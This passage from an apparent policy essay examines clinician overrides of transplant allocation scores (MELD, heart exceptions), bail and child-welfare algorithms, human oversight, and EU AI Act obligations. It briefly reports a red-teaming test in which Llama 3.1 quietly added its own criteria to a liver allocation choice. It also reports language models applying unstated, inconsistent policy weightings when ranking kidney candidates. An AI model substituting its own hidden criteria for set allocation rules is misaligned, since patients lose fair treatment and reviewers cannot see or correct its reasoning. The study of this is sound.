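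The rise back to 45 requests could mean that more of these patients were joining the list or that programs had found new gaps in the formula. Some gaps remained, since the guidance for the 2023 composite score still suggests extra points for some of these patients.

For livers, one of the missing variables was sodium. Programs often sought exceptions for patients whose abdominal fluid no longer responded to treatment, and low blood sodium is common in such patients. The OPTN approved a formula with sodium in 2014 and put it into use in 2016. Dale and colleagues give it as:

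MELD-Na = MELD + 1.32 × (137 − Na) − 0.033 × MELD × (137 − Na)

Na is the sodium level in millimoles per liter, and values above 137 count as 137. The patient in the earlier example had a MELD of 21. A sodium of 127 adds 13.2 points and subtracts 6.9, for a new score of about 27. At a MELD of 40 the two terms cancel out, so low sodium raises the score most for patients whose other results look moderate.

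Exceptions did not reveal every error. Women tend to have less muscle than men and so produce less creatinine, which makes their kidneys look healthier. If a man and a woman have equally damaged kidneys, but his creatinine is 1.5 and hers is 1.2, she scores 2.1 points lower under the 2002 formula. No doctor would request an exception for a patient because she is a woman, and a two-point difference is hard to notice in one person. Across thousands of patients, the difference lowered women's transplant rates, and Dale and colleagues report that adding sodium made the disparity worse. The extra points for women in MELD 3.0 are meant to correct this. According to an estimate made before its adoption, the new formula would prevent at least 20 deaths a year on the waiting list.

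Standard measures of overall accuracy can also miss errors like this. The c-statistic rose only from 0.862 under MELD-Na to 0.869 under MELD 3.0. The kidney donor index used to predict a failure rate about 20% higher if the donor was Black. Removing race from the index changed its c-statistic only from 0.640 to 0.639, according to a study that Dale and colleagues cite. Both changes affect which patients get organs, even though they barely moved the c-statistic.

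In one US cohort of children waiting for livers from 2016 to 2021, 58% received an exception. The children's formula underestimated their risk of death compared with adults', so programs routinely asked for more points. If most patients need an exception, review boards do much of the ranking, and a child whose program is slow to apply falls behind. The OPTN revised the children's formula in July 2023, on the same day it introduced MELD 3.0.

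Exception use has not reliably fallen after a revision. It fell after the 2015 lung change and again when the OPTN corrected the lung score's blood-type points in 2023, but it rose sharply after the 2018 heart reform. *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board* reports that it also rose after the OPTN revised the criteria for children's hearts in 2016, and that after that change children with exceptions had lower mortality than those who met the standard criteria. For livers, the effect of the new formulas is hard to separate from the effects of the national review board and smaller exception scores, both introduced in 2019. Both lung changes corrected a specific flaw in a continuous score, whereas the heart reforms redrew categories, which left new groups of patients just outside them and gave programs new reasons to request exceptions.

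### How exceptions hide the risk they correct

Statisticians update these formulas using records of what happened to earlier patients on the waiting list. Exceptions distort those records, because when a patient gets an early transplant, no one can observe how long they would have survived without it.

Suppose 100 patients have a complication that the formula ignores. Half have a severe form, and 60% of them would die within 90 days without a transplant. The other half have a mild form, and 20% of them would die. The true average risk is therefore 40%. Now suppose exceptions get all 50 severe patients a transplant within days. Ten of the 50 mild patients left waiting die, so the complication appears to carry a risk of only 20%. A new formula based on these records would award too few points for it. If the OPTN then ended the exceptions because the formula now covered the complication, more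 severe patients would die waiting for a transplant.

Standard survival methods assume that patients who receive early transplants would otherwise have had the same risk as similar patients who are still waiting. That assumption is reasonable when the recorded data capture how sick people are. It is weakest for exceptions, because programs request them to account for what the data leave out. A more powerful model still has this problem. Dale and colleagues describe a machine-learning score for livers that reduced deaths in simulations, but it too had to be trained on patients whose risk without a transplant could no longer be observed once they received one.

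Patients whose requests failed provide some of the missing information. For example, those the old regional liver boards turned down were more likely to die waiting. The national board chooses reviewers at random, which allows a better test, because some patients will get a strict panel and others a lenient one, regardless of how sick they are. Comparing the two groups would give a fairer estimate of the risk without an exception, at least for borderline cases.

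Researchers would also need to know what information the reviewers had. Exception requests for adult hearts are written as free text, so the details that persuaded a board are hard to use in the next formula. If the form recorded those details as structured data, each approved exception could help identify the variable missing from the score.

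## Whether the transplant record applies to AI allocation

Almost all the evidence on overrides in transplantation comes from systems that use published rules and formulas with few inputs. An AI system that ranks patients might instead be a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs, or a language model that reads medical notes. Clinicians could override it for the same reasons, but checking whether they were right would be harder.

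### What makes transplant overrides easy to study

MELD 3.0 uses five blood tests and the patient's sex, so a doctor who thinks a score is too low can see which result is responsible and explain why it misleads. Outsiders can also check published formulas. Doctors who checked Britain's score found that it made an implausible prediction for liver cancer, but their letter appeared five years after the scheme began, so publishing a formula does not guarantee that anyone will spot a mistake quickly.

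The US registry also follows patients after a decision, and match runs show who else was in line for each organ. Ahn and colleagues used these records to count the candidates who would have ranked ahead of patients whose heart exceptions the boards later refused. Because the supply of organs is fixed, researchers can trace any harm an override does to other patients. If a hospital used AI to decide which outpatients to see first, an override might delay dozens of people by a few days each, and probably nobody would record whose health suffered.

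Transplant scoring has a public formula, a shared record of outcomes and specialists at other hospitals who review exception requests. Many AI systems have none of these. This contrast is an inference from how companies and hospitals usually build and run AI systems, and some systems will be more open than others.

Transplantation is therefore close to a best case for studying overrides, but its records still have gaps. The heart registry does not record when boards vote, and some OPO staff have made open offers by text message.

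### What changes when the score is an AI model

The US liver system has already chosen a formula over a machine-learning model. In 2018 researchers published the Optimized Prediction of Mortality (OPOM), a machine-learning score that reduced deaths in simulations. Dale and colleagues report that the OPTN instead approved MELD 3.0, a formula that came three years later, because people could verify and understand it more easily. Only OPOM's developers had validated their model. OPOM used the same variables as MELD, so a short list of inputs is not enough to make a model easy to understand.

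People can test a model they do not understand if they can run it themselves. The patient Sarah Meredith did this with Britain's liver score by changing one number at a time. The same method works on a learned model, although it takes more work when the input is a page of clinical notes. Being able to run a model may therefore matter as much as the model's simplicity.

Frequent updates to an AI model would make it harder to learn from overrides, because evidence that doctors were right to distrust one version might not apply to the next. The OPTN has used three main versions of MELD since 2002. Ahn and colleagues' study of heart exceptions drew on more than six years of requests, and a developer could replace an AI model many times in that period. Leaving a score unchanged can also cause problems. Dale and colleagues report that MELD's predictions became less accurate as the causes of liver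 disease changed.

The number of contested decisions could also overwhelm any board. The national liver board reviewed about 5,300 requests a year in its early period, with five reviewers for each. If a health service used AI to set priorities for a million patients a year, and clinicians contested 5% of the results, there would be 50,000 cases to review, more than nine times the liver board's load. With five reviewers per case, that would require 250,000 votes.

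Language models could add to reviewers' workload even where the score stays the same. Programs argue for adult heart exceptions in free text, and a language model can draft a persuasive letter in seconds. Programs might then file requests they now consider too weak to be worth the time, and reviewers would learn less from how carefully a program had made its case. The OPTN might respond by having another model read the letters. These are predictions, and no transplant evidence exists yet to test them.

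### Where AI is already in use or under test

The most automated part of US exception review, the approval of standard liver requests, uses written criteria, not a learned model. Researchers have tested learned models mainly on past data. Guan and colleagues' model for predicting which donors' kidneys will go unused, for example, played no part in allocating kidneys. If an OPO used such a model to identify kidneys at risk of going unused, or a similar one to predict which program would accept a kidney, surgeons would still decide whether to accept each offer they received. But the prediction could determine which programs received offers, and a surgeon's right to refuse would not help patients at programs the OPO never called.

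Researchers have also tried language models as rankers. In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro on OPTN kidney records. They first asked the models whether each of five kidneys suited each of five candidates. A pair was suitable if the donor and candidate had compatible blood types, heights within 12.5 cm of each other and weights within 15 kg. When the prompt stated these criteria, the models were right in 80% to 88% of trials. Claude never approved an unsuitable pair but rejected half of the suitable ones.

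A few lines of ordinary code would have made no errors on this task. The three models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The second experiment is more relevant today because it had no correct answer. For each of 20 kidneys, the models ranked 15 candidates who all met the criteria. The researchers shuffled the candidates three times and ran each order five times. Some candidates' positions changed between trials, most of all with GPT-4o. For one kidney, all three models favored candidates who lived near the donor and put the two with blood type AB last, since people with that type can accept kidneys from donors of any blood type.

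Those principles are defensible, but they are policy choices. The OPTN makes such choices through committees and public comment. Here the weighting of the factors came from the models, and it was not always the same.

Murray and colleagues also found that the models' choices depended on which facts the prompt included. When the prompt omitted blood type, height and weight, Claude and GPT-4o picked a higher proportion of women than there was among the candidates, and Gemini picked a higher proportion of men. This does not prove bias, because the women and men may have differed in waiting time or location, and the sample of 20 kidneys was small.

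*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a model adding its own criteria to an allocation decision. A tester asked Llama 3.1 to choose between two liver patients, and it chose the woman with the higher MELD score, 28, as the US ranking would. But it also counted her normal weight in her favor, and it treated the chance that alcohol-related liver disease would improve with abstinence as a reason against the other patient. MELD takes neither factor into account. A reviewer who saw only the final choice would not have noticed the added criteria.

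Murray and colleagues mention that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation announced a project in 2024 to apply language models to organ allocation. In the US, review boards and surgeons still make the decisions that require judgment.

### Judges who overrule a bail score

The best measurements of whether people improve on a score come from outside medicine. In many US states, judges see an algorithmic risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) tested whether judges made better decisions when they overruled the algorithm.

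One study examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained about 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released more than half of those it recommended detaining.

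Some judges are more lenient than others, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 83 with the lowest scores. On average, the judges' choices raised this misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

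Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, or how long a transplant recipient would have lived without the organ. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the results of lenient judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. If they had assumed only the best and worst possible behavior instead, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several other estimation methods gave results similar to the main one.

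The judges who improved on the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have distinguished the two groups. In a survey, the judges who improved on it said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Such counts could also mislead in transplantation, where the regional heart boards have almost identical approval rates but may differ in how well they identify the sickest patients.

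The 90% figure itself should not be applied to transplant clinicians. Bail judges in this city have one legal goal, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, so a single outcome can measure their accuracy. Organ policy has several goals, including fairness and longer survival, and Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to apply when decision-makers may have more than one. The judges also typically decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, whereas a liver doctor may have known the patient for years.

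Medical studies give mixed evidence on whether departures from guidelines are justified. One found that most departures from guidelines for a heart rhythm disorder were not justified by measurable differences between patients. Another found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

People's use of a score also depends on who will blame them for a mistake. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding a recommendation changed judges' bail decisions in Kentucky even though the underlying predictions stayed the same. Albright, the economist who studied the change, found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Judges may have felt safer releasing someone if they could point to the recommendation afterward.

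Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct barely changed. Transplant surgeons have a similar reason for caution, because a failed transplant counts against their program. An AI recommendation to accept a risky kidney might therefore change a surgeon's decision by offering protection from blame if the transplant fails, even if it added no information.

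### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

An older study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), gives a more favorable picture of human judgment. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child welfare hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each family. Workers decided which calls to investigate but needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call with one of the highest scores. The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. The paper uses the fault to examine whether workers had noticed when a score was wrong.

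The study compared the score on the worker's screen with the score the model should have produced for 11,802 calls. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the underrated families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

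Workers were less successful when a score was too high. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the system flagged for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it flagged by mistake, so they caught some of the false alarms but still investigated most of them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well partly because they could still look up the families' records, and had learned to do so before the score existed. The fault often replaced real information with zeros, so a worker who opened the file could see history that was missing from the score. Wrong weights on correct information would be harder to notice. The researchers also raise the possibility, which they could not test, that people trained after the score was introduced are worse at spotting errors.

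Unlike bail, this case resembles organ allocation in that investigating one family tended to mean not investigating another. Workers investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the score was introduced, probably because the county could not afford more.

| | Organ exceptions | Bail | Child welfare screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who departs from the score | The patient's own doctors, with review by clinicians elsewhere | A judge | A hotline worker, with a supervisor for the highest scores |
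| Who can lose from a bad override | Patients lower on the list | The defendant or the public | The family, or a child in a case nobody investigates |
| What nobody can observe | How long a recipient would have lived without the organ | What a detained defendant would have done | What a visit would have found in a case the worker dismissed |

Judges and hotline workers are supposed to be neutral, whereas a transplant doctor makes requests on behalf of a patient. Studies of bail and child welfare can show how well people predict, but they offer little evidence of how people behave when they want a particular result. The transplant record offers more, and should apply best to AI systems whose users also represent one of the people competing for the resource. Scores that rank homeless people for scarce housing would be a closer comparison than bail, because a caseworker may also be an advocate,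 and moving one person up pushes someone else down.

### Does human oversight give false assurance?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, that call for people to oversee algorithms. He found that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies can also make matters worse, because an agency may adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

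Adult heart exceptions fit part of this description. A board of experts reviews every request, but it approves 97% of them and often votes after the transplant, so the review offers less protection than it seems to. Green is mainly concerned about automation bias, in which people trust an algorithm too much. Heart reviewers seem instead to defer to the colleague who disagrees with the ranking.

Transplantation provides little evidence about automation bias. Transplant clinicians always have a reason to question the score, because their own patient benefits if it is found to be too low. An employee who processes hundreds of AI recommendations a day for strangers lacks that incentive.

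The case for human judgment is that people find real errors, as lung specialists did with pulmonary hypertension. The Allegheny workers caught many families whose risk had been scored too low, without knowing that the software had a fault. Green's evidence concerns how reliably people catch mistakes, so a few successes do not refute him, but they do show that some errors would be missed if people were replaced entirely.

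People seem most likely to catch an error when it is large in a single case and they have information the model lacks. They are poor at catching small errors that affect thousands of people, such as MELD's disadvantage for women. An AI system could make both kinds of error. Exceptions have worked for unusual patients, but that is no reason to expect the same reviewers to find a slight bias against a large group.

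Green would shift the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before using it. The OPTN already does a version of the last step, since it normally seeks public comment before changing a formula. It has been much weaker on evidence. For years, it let adult heart exceptions take effect before review without clear documentation of why.

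### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act treats the power to override as protection against harm. In organ allocation, an override can also shift harm to another patient, because it changes who gets the organ. The article does not require the overseer to consider the people who would lose out or to get a colleague's agreement. Its only two-person requirement is for confirming matches made by certain biometric identification systems. National transplant rules could still require more.

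The Act may not cover an organ score, which would first have to count as AI. MELD runs on a computer, as the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require of any AI system. But Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) quotes a passage excluding systems that speed up or approximate established methods such as linear or logistic regression.

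Another passage suggests that long use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* calls this reasoning bizarre because a system's age should be irrelevant. MELD came from a regression model and has ranked patients since 2002, so it probably falls outside the definition of an AI system. A machine-learning replacement such as OPOM probably falls inside it, even though it would do the same job.

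The second test is how the system is used. The Act lists AI used by or on behalf of public authorities to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this to include some ranking of people who already qualify. One example is an AI system that distributes limited hours of home care among eligible people. Organ allocation looks very similar, so a learned organ score run by or for a public authority would probably be high-risk, although the healthcare examples do not mention organs. The classification could also depend on the legal status of the body that runs the list.

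Software that helps with exception requests could be classed as exempt or high-risk, depending on what it does. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a tool can be exempt if it only summarizes medical reports for an official who must then review the relevant information. A chatbot is high-risk if its legal advice on an individual case influences the official's decision. By analogy, a model that shortened a doctor's letter might be exempt from the oversight duty, while one that recommended approval would not. In practice, the two models may differ little if the summary leaves out a detail that would have changed the reviewer's mind.

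None of these duties applies yet to high-risk systems, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed them. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed obligations. National Law Review reports that the compliance date for stand-alone systems, which would include most allocation tools, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2, 2028, so an organ score that qualified as a medical device might get the later date.

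Systems already in use when the rules begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a fixed model could stay exempt for a long time. However, datalawgy (2026) notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.
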